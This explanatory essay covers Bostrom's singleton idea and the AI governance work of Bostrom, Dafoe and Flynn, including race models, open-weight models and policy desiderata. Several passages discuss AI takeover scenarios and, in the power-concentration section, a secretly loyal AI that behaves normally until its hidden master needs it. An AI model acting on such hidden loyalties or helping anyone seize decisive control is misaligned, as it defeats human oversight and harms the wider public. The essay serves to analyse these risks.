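# Singletons and the governance of advanced AI: the policy work of Nick Bostrom and Allan Dafoe

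## What a singleton is and how it became a policy question

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and first used it in this sense in remarks he published in 2002. At the time, he used it to think about the distant future. From the mid-2010s, Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford University, including the political scientist Allan Dafoe, took up the more practical question of what governments and AI developers should do if advanced AI could give one state, company or person power over everyone else. The main dispute, both within the group's work and with its critics, is over how much central control the technology requires and who could be trusted with that control.

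### The definition and its reach

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note published in a philosophy journal in 2006, names two powers that a singleton's top agency would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power is harder to achieve, since a United Nations with its own tax revenue would still fall short if a great power could defy it without consequences. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

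A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could meet the definition. So could a superintelligent machine, one far beyond human abilities, if it were powerful enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds the "transcending upload", a biological mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent.

His remaining examples involve no government. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. Another example is a moral code that requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate world society towards goals, it is a singleton.

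This stretches the word "agency" a long way, since nobody can petition a code or vote it out. Bostrom argues that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had made an agreement and kept it. An ordinary world government is therefore only one of many types of singleton. A singleton could contain many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and so be almost impossible to notice in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative or prone to expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies often are, though he grants that some singletons would be.

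### What a singleton could solve and what it could ruin

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level of decision-making. Arms races, the most familiar of these, are costly even when no war follows, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. Another problem is a race to colonize space, in which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that competing colonists would burn up shared resources if there were no singleton. Finally, evolutionary competition may favor ways of living that nobody would choose, and a singleton could change which traits succeed.

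The fourth problem, extreme inequality, bears most directly on AI. A state, an elite group or a single person might gain a decisive technological advantage, for instance through superintelligence, and use it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. Bostrom notes that the winner might then form a singleton. He also suggests that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. A singleton could therefore be the feared outcome or the protection against it, depending on who founds it, when, and on what terms. The case for founding one early depends on whether there are good reasons to think its founders would behave better than the later winner.

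But a singleton could also be bad. When a state goes bad, other states limit the damage. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, technology from abroad may filter in, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom points out that none of these mechanisms would work in a bad singleton, because there would be no other societies outside it. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce this risk. But that variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it, so it is a weaker safeguard than independent neighbors.

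Creating a singleton also carries risks, above all if one nation tries to do it by force while its opponents are still strong. Trying to prevent one can be costly and dangerous too. A singleton might also be permanent, because surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could let it suppress every internal challenge.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He treats this as an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". He doesn't give a numerical probability or a date.

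Bostrom's first piece of evidence is that people have organized themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and now regional alliances. If this trend continues, it would lead to a single top level of organization. The evidence is suggestive at best, because several units have remained at the top at every stage so far, and the number of sovereign states rose steeply after 1945 as the European empires broke up.

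Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and AI might make a singleton easier to form, though cryptography might make a strongly centralized one harder. Bostrom sees two main routes to a singleton. An agency that gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Alternatively, broad support for a singleton could grow as coordination problems became more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

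A better argument for the hypothesis follows from his remark about permanence, although he does not spell it out. If singletons last forever and multipolar worlds do not, even a small chance of a singleton forming in each period adds up. With a 1 percent chance per century, a singleton would be more likely than not after 69 centuries. This assumes that civilization survives that long, that the chance never falls to zero, and that singletons are permanent, which no one has been able to observe. The hypothesis also implies little about this century, so someone could accept it and still think that AI policy should assume a world of many powers for the lifetime of everyone now alive.

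### One agency or several, few rulers or many

The definition concerns how many agencies there are at the highest level and leaves open how many people direct them. A single world authority and rule by a small clique can occur separately, but people debating AI and power often treat them as the same danger.

| | Many people direct it | A few people direct it |
|---|---|---|
| **One agency at the top** | A democratic world republic | A world dictatorship |
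| **Several agencies at the top** | A world of independent democracies | A world of rival dictatorships |

Worlds in the lower row are multipolar, meaning that several independent powers remain at the highest level and none can bind the rest. The present world is a mixture of the two lower cases. Keeping it multipolar would rule out a world dictatorship, but would not by itself stop small groups from capturing individual states.

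In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility that...*, Dafoe described one way small groups could capture power without a singleton. Many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons whose chain of command bypasses human soldiers could remove that protection. Several governments could acquire such weapons at about the same time, and each could become secure against its own people without any of them dominating the others.

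Either condition can lead to the other. A ruler who has captured a state might go on to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Bostrom called this a decisive lead in 2005, but the newer term is now usual. The holder could also choose not to dominate its rivals, which would leave the world multipolar. In the other direction, officials of a world republic might seize power for themselves, and no foreign power would exist to oppose them.

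A superintelligent machine is hard to place in the table because it could present two different problems. It might pursue goals that nobody wanted, in which case no people direct it. If it instead does what it is told, the question is who gives the orders.

The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. Dafoe explained it in a 2017 talk at EA Global, a conference for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The worry, which he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a system will optimize very effectively for a goal that its makers specified wrongly, not that machines will wake up and turn on their makers. *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford wrote for the 2021 assessment of British research, describes the problem more broadly, as how to create controls that make superintelligence beneficial to humanity. The difference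 is important because a machine that faithfully serves a tyrant would meet the first standard but not the second.

That gap is the political problem of how to ensure that those whom AI empowers use it for the common good. In the same talk, Dafoe asked what voting rules an organization should use when deciding how to test and deploy a superintelligence. He said that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, were already asking such questions.

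The two problems are linked by how much time developers have. Dafoe described, and found plausible, the conjecture that making a system's values match human ones may be fairly easy for developers who have enough time to test it and almost impossible for those who do not. If so, a race between companies or countries could leave a solvable technical problem unsolved, and someone has to be able to slow the race. Twelve years earlier, Bostrom had given the same reason, in general terms, for wanting a singleton.

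### The Oxford group and its papers

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to bring together philosophers, computer scientists, economists and others to work on large questions about humanity's future. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, traces its turn towards AI to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI grew too long for that book and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. Members then came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because someone would still have to get developers and governments to use it.

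Dafoe took charge of that side of the work. He had been a professor at Yale, where, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he studied peace between great powers and the role of reputation and honor in causing wars. Sandberg says he joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, while the University of Oxford dates both his post there and the founding of the Centre for the Governance of AI, now usually called GovAI, to 2018. Both can be right, since the host of his 2017 talk introduced him as a Yale professor with a research affiliation at the institute. In May 2018 he described a group of almost a dozen people, and one of the questions he set for it was what institutions a system of global governance should have. Carrick Flynn, a Yale-trained lawyer, had started at the institute as a volunteer doing menial office work. He became GovAI's founding assistant director,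 according to CSET's *Carrick Flynn*.

The papers came out in this order:

- **2005:** Bostrom's note on singletons.
- **2017:** Bostrom's article on whether AI developers should share their work openly, in the journal *Global Policy*.
- **2018:** Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance.
- **2020:** a book chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on what policy for superintelligence should aim at. A version was already in circulation by May 2018 under the title *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*.
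- **2021:** a study by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

GovAI had become the Future of Humanity Institute's largest team when it left the university in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, citing "administrative headwinds" in its final statement. This is the institute's side, and Sandberg acknowledges that his history is not unbiased.

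GovAI is now an independent American nonprofit with a British subsidiary. Ben Garfinkel, another former member of the institute, directs it. Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and is its director of research, according to *Media resources and contact information*, a page about him for journalists. Flynn moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which now lists him as an alumnus. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon and came second in the Democratic primary, with about half as many votes as the winner, according to figures on the EA Forum.

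Dafoe went to Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose power the group had been studying. GovAI's *Team* page lists him in 2026 as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance there. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, went to OpenAI and then into government. She is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI.

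## Bostrom on openness: why sharing AI widely could make coordination harder

When OpenAI started in December 2015, its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as MIT Technology Review reported in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether that kind of sharing would be good for the world. Unless he specifies otherwise, he uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He concludes that openness is probably good for now but could be dangerous close to the arrival of superintelligence, mainly because the leading developer would have no time to be careful.

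### Three effects of sharing

In the near term, releasing AI software freely spreads its benefits, because software costs almost nothing to copy. A rule forcing every company to share might weaken the incentive to invest, but a single lab choosing to share more would probably speed up progress. For the longer term, Bostrom judges openness by three effects it has on the control problem and the political problem.

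Openness may bring advanced AI sooner. More people alive today would then live to benefit from it, since almost 1 percent of them die each year, and superintelligence might prevent other dangers such as engineered pandemics. But the world would have less time to prepare, and extra openness would speed up safety work less than other AI research because safety researchers already share their work fairly freely. Bostrom gives these effects little weight because he expects a slight increase in openness to change the pace of AI development only modestly.

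Openness may also draw in outside experts. Developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because tests give clearer feedback on ability. Outsiders could correct that bias, and they may care more than insiders about safety, which benefits everyone. An unusually careful project might lose focus by letting others in, though Bostrom notes that most groups will believe they are unusually careful.

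Bostrom worries most that openness would make the race to develop AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. The leader then loses the margin it may need to solve the control problem.

Suppose that developers need six more months to finish the controls once the rest of the AI works, and can't finish them sooner. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still be three months ahead. One with a two-month lead could end up four months behind a rival that skipped it. The number of rivals also matters, because one careless team is enough to cause harm. If each rival had an independent 10 percent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be 10 percent with one rival and 65 percent with ten.

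Bostrom's other example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A few months' head start would not be enough, because a rival's unsafe AI would soon catch up. The careful developer would need vastly more hardware, or some way to stop others from launching faster systems. Bostrom suggests that a frontrunner with enough of a lead could use the time to arrange global coordination, for instance by forming a singleton. This plan relies heavily on the frontrunner, which would in effect decide for everyone else which AI is acceptable.

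### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled the worry about racing mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

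Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain, ε*se*/µ, equals the cost, ε/*n*. This gives

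*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if the result is above 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With µ set at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
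| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more hostility between them make disaster more likely here. However, when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, disaster is also more likely when teams can see everyone's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

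In the model, openness could raise or lower the risk. Shared code would let more teams compete, but Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (*e* × *n*), so halving the enmity would offset doubling the number of teams. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger in practice. It also leaves out governments and assumes that teams judge the risks correctly. It explains how sensible developers could race into a disaster, but it doesn't estimate how likely real developers are to do so.

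### Less capture, but less coordination

If many developers have similar AI, a single company or small group is less likely to monopolize the benefits, which Bostrom finds attractive. But for much the same reason, a singleton also becomes less likely, which he thinks might be catastrophic. Someone can consistently oppose rule by a few and still want a singleton, since a singleton could answer to billions of people.

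Openness might not even prevent capture. Suppose that building the AI takes three key ideas, and that a large group has a 50 percent chance of finding each one while a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance. If none of the ideas are public, the group is 125 times as likely as the researcher to find all three. If two are public, it is only five times as likely to find the last. Openness therefore gives a small group a better chance of taking everything when powerful hardware is already plentiful and one final idea could set off a very rapid advance. When hardware is scarce, openness favors whoever can afford it, usually existing governments and large companies.

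Bostrom has two main fears about a multipolar world. One is that some technology will make attack much easier than defense. He imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and ruinously expensive to guard against. With many independent powers, someone would eventually release it by accident, in a war or for blackmail. Cyberweapons or drones might also favor attackers this way. Nobody knows whether such a technology exists, but if one does, a world that cannot coordinate has no reliable way to stop its use.

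His other fear is a population explosion of digital minds, software workers that might have feelings. An owner profits from each new copy that earns more than its electricity and hardware cost, so competition would push numbers up until each new copy, working as hard as possible, barely paid for itself. A country that passed laws to protect these minds could lose the business to countries without such laws, because software moves easily. Data centers are harder to move, though, so an agreement among the countries that host most of them might provide much of this protection without a singleton.

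### The case for spreading AI widely

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that the best defense against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower". This is a serious argument because Bostrom's case for protecting the leading developer's head start works only if the developer uses it to improve safety, and a secretive company might use it to gain power. Bostrom also concedes that a closer race looks better for people already alive. If a future civilization is astronomically rich, a modest share would do almost as much for a person as a huge one, so the priority is to avoid being left with nothing.

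Today the argument is mostly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists their benefits. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs, no provider can change or withdraw it, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, adds that open models help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. Without open models, Hugging Face would have had to rely on OpenAI or a competitor for tools of that quality.

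Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Later evidence supports Papadatos on speed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Faster updates would narrow that window, so the attackers' advantage here is weaker than the permanent one Bostrom feared. Still, anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and AISI stresses that nobody can recall one after release. Owners of closed models can repair their safeguards, though these are weak too.

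Bostrom argues that having many AIs would not by itself protect humans, though some hope the AIs would keep each other in check if one went wrong. The presence of many competing modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species. AIs built from shared code might all have the same flaw, and openness makes shared code more likely. AIs might also fail through their interactions, as trading algorithms did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010.

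Bostrom considers a better version of this idea, in which AIs with different goals compete to serve people, much as companies do. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without such a state, he suggests, humans might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, trying to stay safe by siding with a strong power. This is a good answer to the hope that AIs will restrain each other, but a weaker answer to Musk's original worry that people with AI would dominate people without it.

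### What to share, and for how long

Bostrom does not recommend general secrecy. He thinks developers should share safety methods, provided this doesn't reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about goals and governance, since rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to rush. He sees both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities. It would help society prepare and help governments see when to take control of a project, but in the race model such knowledge raises the risk.

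Code and scientific ideas that a lab publishes long before superintelligence will probably have spread by the critical stage anyway, so a lab could share now and close later. But if it can stop sharing once AI becomes powerful, its openness today is not a credible promise to share the benefits, and if it cannot stop, it gives up the lead that would let it pause.

OpenAI's history illustrates the problem. Bostrom described openness as part of the company's brand identity, but the research group Epoch AI lists OpenAI's leading models of 2026 as available only through the company's own service. OpenAI did release the weights of a less capable model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. It cannot withdraw those weights, but it is not obliged to release the weights of future models.

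Developers could avoid the dilemma by sharing the gains and keeping the code private. Bostrom suggests that they could own stock in each other or form joint ventures. In *Clopen AI*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) proposed dividing the technical information instead. Developers would share papers, data and the code that defines a system's objective, but hold back the code that pursues it. Outsiders could then check whose values the system served. This check would reveal less about today's language models, which acquire much of their behavior from training data.

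### Is computing power now the main gap?

Bostrom predicted that shared software would leave computing power and data as the main differences between developers. Open-weight models are an imperfect test of this prediction because whoever downloads one gets the product of an expensive training run as well as code. The leading closed developers also keep many of their methods secret, so the software is only partly shared.

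Open models are months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026, or six on a stricter test. An earlier study had put it at three. On hacking skills, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025, while Epoch AI estimated six to seven in October. The lag may be longer than public tests suggest, because companies do not always release their best models and open models do worse on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on those tests, against four to six on public ones.

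Open developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 11 times as much to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored almost as high. Elon Musk's xAI used about 86 times as much as Moonshot for Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and Moonshot had newer methods, but computing power alone still does not explain the ranking.

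The US government is nevertheless relying on it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it says will stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centers in third countries (BIS 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that suppliers now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. While tightening control over hardware, the rule formally removed an export-control category for model weights that dated from January 2025.

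Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would fit Bostrom's prediction, but the forecast comes from unnamed sources and was made a week after the chip rule took effect. Chinese labs also face limits on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Z.ai's next model to both the chip rule and blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic. Because a rival's answers are a kind of data, these reports fit Bostrom's original pair, computing power and data, better than computing power alone.

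Both restrictions tightened at about the same time, so it would be unclear which one caused a longer lag in 2027. Comparing Chinese developers with open-weight developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, could help separate the two. The new limit on remote access is not aimed at developers outside China, but they may face the same blocks on distillation. If only the Chinese developers fell further behind, limits on computing power would be the more likely cause.

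### Can a leader still pause?

In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. So a leading company gave up a release over safety despite competition. Bostrom, however, was asking whether a leader could stop making its system smarter for something like six months, and OpenAI released another model within about two months.

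It would be much harder for the leading developer to stop for six months. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other on its capability index, while the best open models trailed the leader by an average of eight points. These four companies kept their best models closed, so a race can be close even when the most capable models aren't shared. If the leader paused, closed rivals would probably overtake it first. Open-weight developers might then reach the level where it stopped, although those that learn from the leader's models would slow down too.

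A leading developer would have to stop training more capable systems for about six months to work on an unsolved control problem, while its rivals carried on, to settle the question. Bostrom's fear would look exaggerated if the developer could still compete afterwards, but he would have been right if it cut that work short because a rival was catching up. His slower, safer AI would be tested by whether a company could sell it alongside faster, riskier products and remain a leading developer.

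## Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on what policy for superintelligence should aim at

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) list twelve qualities, which they call desiderata, that anyone should want in a plan for governing superintelligence. Several favor spreading wealth and power widely, but one may require that somebody be able to take control of the world.

### Arguing across political differences

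People with different politics are unlikely to agree on one set of goals for AI, so Bostrom and colleagues look for changes of emphasis that most people could accept. Someone who now gives weight X to an aim, such as economic equality, should give it a new weight, f_Y(X), in the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring.

In the simplest case, f adds the same amount to everyone's weight. If it adds 2 on a ten-point scale, a socialist who gives equality a weight of 7 should move to 9, and a libertarian who gives it 2 should move to 4. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point, and here the points are political positions. The function can also be more complicated. For example, some kinds of inequality might stop mattering in a very rich world, while others might matter more.

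The method fails if the arrows point in unrelated directions. f is then just a lookup table with a separate entry for each ideology, and people have to go back to arguing about whose values are right. The method also depends on the facts in Y. Bostrom and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence could arrive this century and bring enormous growth and serious danger. A reader who rejects that assumption has no reason to change position.

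The desiderata fall under four headings:

| Heading | Desideratum | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence arrives, soon enough for people now alive to benefit |
| | AI safety | Developers have affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and reasons to use them |
| | Conditional stabilization | If only drastic measures can prevent a catastrophe, someone takes them in time |
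| | Non-turbulence | Political systems adapt without chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains |
| | Epsilon-magnanimity | Aims that few people oppose get at least a tiny share of a vast economy |
| | Continuity | Institutions stay stable, and wealth and power shift no more than necessary |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Nobody mistreats digital minds that can feel |
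| | Population policy | Societies coordinate the creation of new minds, so that copies do not cause mass poverty or swamp elections |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding | Those in charge can think from first principles and understand the technology |
| | Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act quickly worldwide, or can slow AI down |
| | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit new conditions |

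### The power to prevent a catastrophe

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn return to Bostrom's fear of a weapon that is cheap to make and very hard to guard against. Superintelligence might help someone invent one. Stabilization means stopping anyone from using such a weapon. It might involve putting the technology under central control, or monitoring people closely enough to intercept any attempt to use it for destruction.

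Bostrom explained why ordinary government might not be enough in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", an article he was preparing at the time. He imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make nuclear bombs at home from simple materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people, and police who arrived after an explosion would be too late. His hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance.

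Policing can stop individuals, while global governance can stop states from attacking each other or sheltering dangerous projects. Independent states might stop the home bomb-maker if each policed its own territory well, but a singleton that didn't watch its citizens would not. Bostrom's example is therefore a stronger argument for surveillance than for a single world authority, which becomes necessary only if some states can't or won't cooperate.

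The word "conditional" is meant to limit the danger, because drastic measures are desirable only if a catastrophe would happen without them. But someone must be able to take those measures before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this might mean giving one or more actors a feasible way to establish a singleton. They also suggest that it could be worth favoring paths of AI development that give someone a decisive strategic advantage. The condition restricts when the holder should use this power, but the holder would probably be the one to judge whether the condition had been met. The holder could also use the power to stop every political opponent, as well as every dangerous project on Earth.

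Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that the world will need stabilizing, that the holder of the power would succeed 80 percent of the time, and that permanent tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Creating the power is then worthwhile only if the chance of its holder becoming a tyrant is below 16 percent (0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5). If the chance of needing the power is only 1 percent, the limit falls to 1.6 percent. Bostrom and colleagues give no estimates for these quantities, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate them well.

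The need for speed and decisiveness raises a similar problem. Treaties often take years, and Bostrom and colleagues think governments may need to change constitutions and impose global rules much faster than that. They also allow for the alternative of slowing AI down until ordinary politics can keep up. This would require less concentration of authority in an emergency, but developers in a race would need some way to agree on it.

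None of the three process desiderata requires accountability. Bostrom and colleagues discuss accountability, consent and political participation, but mainly as principles that may need rethinking. For example, if a "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's consent might count only if a trustworthy AI had advised them. The likely defense for omitting accountability is that it is desirable anyway, and the list covers only aims that become more important with superintelligence. But Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence makes extreme concentration of power more likely, so by their own method accountability should become more important too.

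### How power could concentrate

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, from permutation, in which people trade places in the ranking. They don't predict either, but they describe four dynamics that could make extreme versions more likely:

1. AI replaces workers, so more income goes to owners of capital, which is less evenly spread than wages.
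2. The first developer of superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Rapid change ruins some people and firms and enriches others, which mostly causes permutation.
4. Automated security and surveillance let a regime survive without support from elites or the public.

More recent work describes in more detail how these dynamics could lead to political control. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, points out that governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and content, because productive workers pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most tax revenue, governments would lose that reason. She also thinks a company that automated AI research could pull far ahead of its competitors and, in an extreme case, outgrow the rest of the world combined.

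The fourth dynamic concerns rulers who already have power, but Hadshar also considers how a small group could seize it. Someone might train military AI to obey an official instead of the law, or hack into many military systems at once. A developer might also build a system that behaved normally until it was needed by whoever it secretly served. Such a system would meet the AI safety desideratum because it would behave as its designer intended. Better methods of control could therefore make this kind of coup easier unless outsiders could inspect the system.

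Hadshar gives more attention than the 2018 paper to the danger that people would not notice they were losing power, because interested parties controlled the AI systems that filtered their news and advice. The experts she consulted disagree about which of these mechanisms matters most. She also notes that seizing one government would not give anyone control of the world, and that strong competition between AI companies could spread power instead.

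Continuity is the desideratum that responds most directly to these dangers, but it is hard to present as politically neutral. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if everyone drew a new place in society at random, poor people would expect to gain and rich people to lose. They reply that people who favor redistribution generally want less inequality, and would gain little satisfaction from seeing a few of the poor swap places with the rich. That is fair, but someone with nothing to lose may still prefer upheaval to an orderly transition that preserves existing fortunes.

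### Two examples of sharing

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue for universal benefit on grounds of fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to the risk of extinction. Nobody could compensate her after an extinction, so they think she should get a share of the gains if things go well.

They also appeal to self-interest. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, so most people would benefit from agreeing beforehand to share the results, much as they benefit from insurance. This applies to power as well as money. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. The average is one life either way (0.1 × 10 = 1), so people who prefer the sure option must value control over ten lives less than ten times as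 much as control over one.

Someone who valued it three times as much would need a 33 percent chance before accepting the gamble, while someone who valued it twenty times as much would accept anything above 5 percent. The argument gives very ambitious people no reason to share, and they are probably the most likely to compete for control of superintelligence.

Epsilon-magnanimity is named after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. In a sufficiently rich world, it may not matter much whether the powerful give away 0.1 percent or 10 percent, as long as they give something. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 percent of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, the payments would total $304 trillion, which would require world output of about $6.1 quadrillion. Output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion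 adjusted for price differences. The economy would have to grow 75-fold on the first measure and 48-fold on the second, which roughly matches their range of 50 to 75.

That is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace the growth would take around 200 years. If the economy doubled every year, as Robin Hanson thinks it could after human-level machine intelligence arrives, it would take about six years. After that growth, average output would be $800,000 per person, so someone living on the payment would get a twentieth of the average. The payment would buy a comfortable life, but little political influence if richer people were also trying to buy it.

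Even this small amount of generosity is more likely when several actors hold power. If each ruler had an independent 10 percent chance of giving nothing, the chance that nobody gave anything would be 10 percent with one ruler and 0.1 percent with three. The argument assumes that any one ruler could afford to pay for everyone and that the others would allow it.

### What the list leaves undecided

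Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn offer their list of aims as criteria for judging policy proposals, and they say it is incomplete. They leave the proposals themselves to later research, because a good plan for one government or company might not suit another. Some readers have struggled to see what the list is for, or how many of the important aims it covers.

The list also has no weights, so readers can use it to identify what a proposal sacrifices but not to decide whether the sacrifice is worth it. The omission is partly deliberate, since the method takes each reader's existing values as its starting point. As a result, two people could accept all twelve desiderata and still disagree about whether to create a singleton, because one cared more about stabilization and the other about continuity.

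### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. The companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rival powers. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might be allowed to own up to 20 percent.

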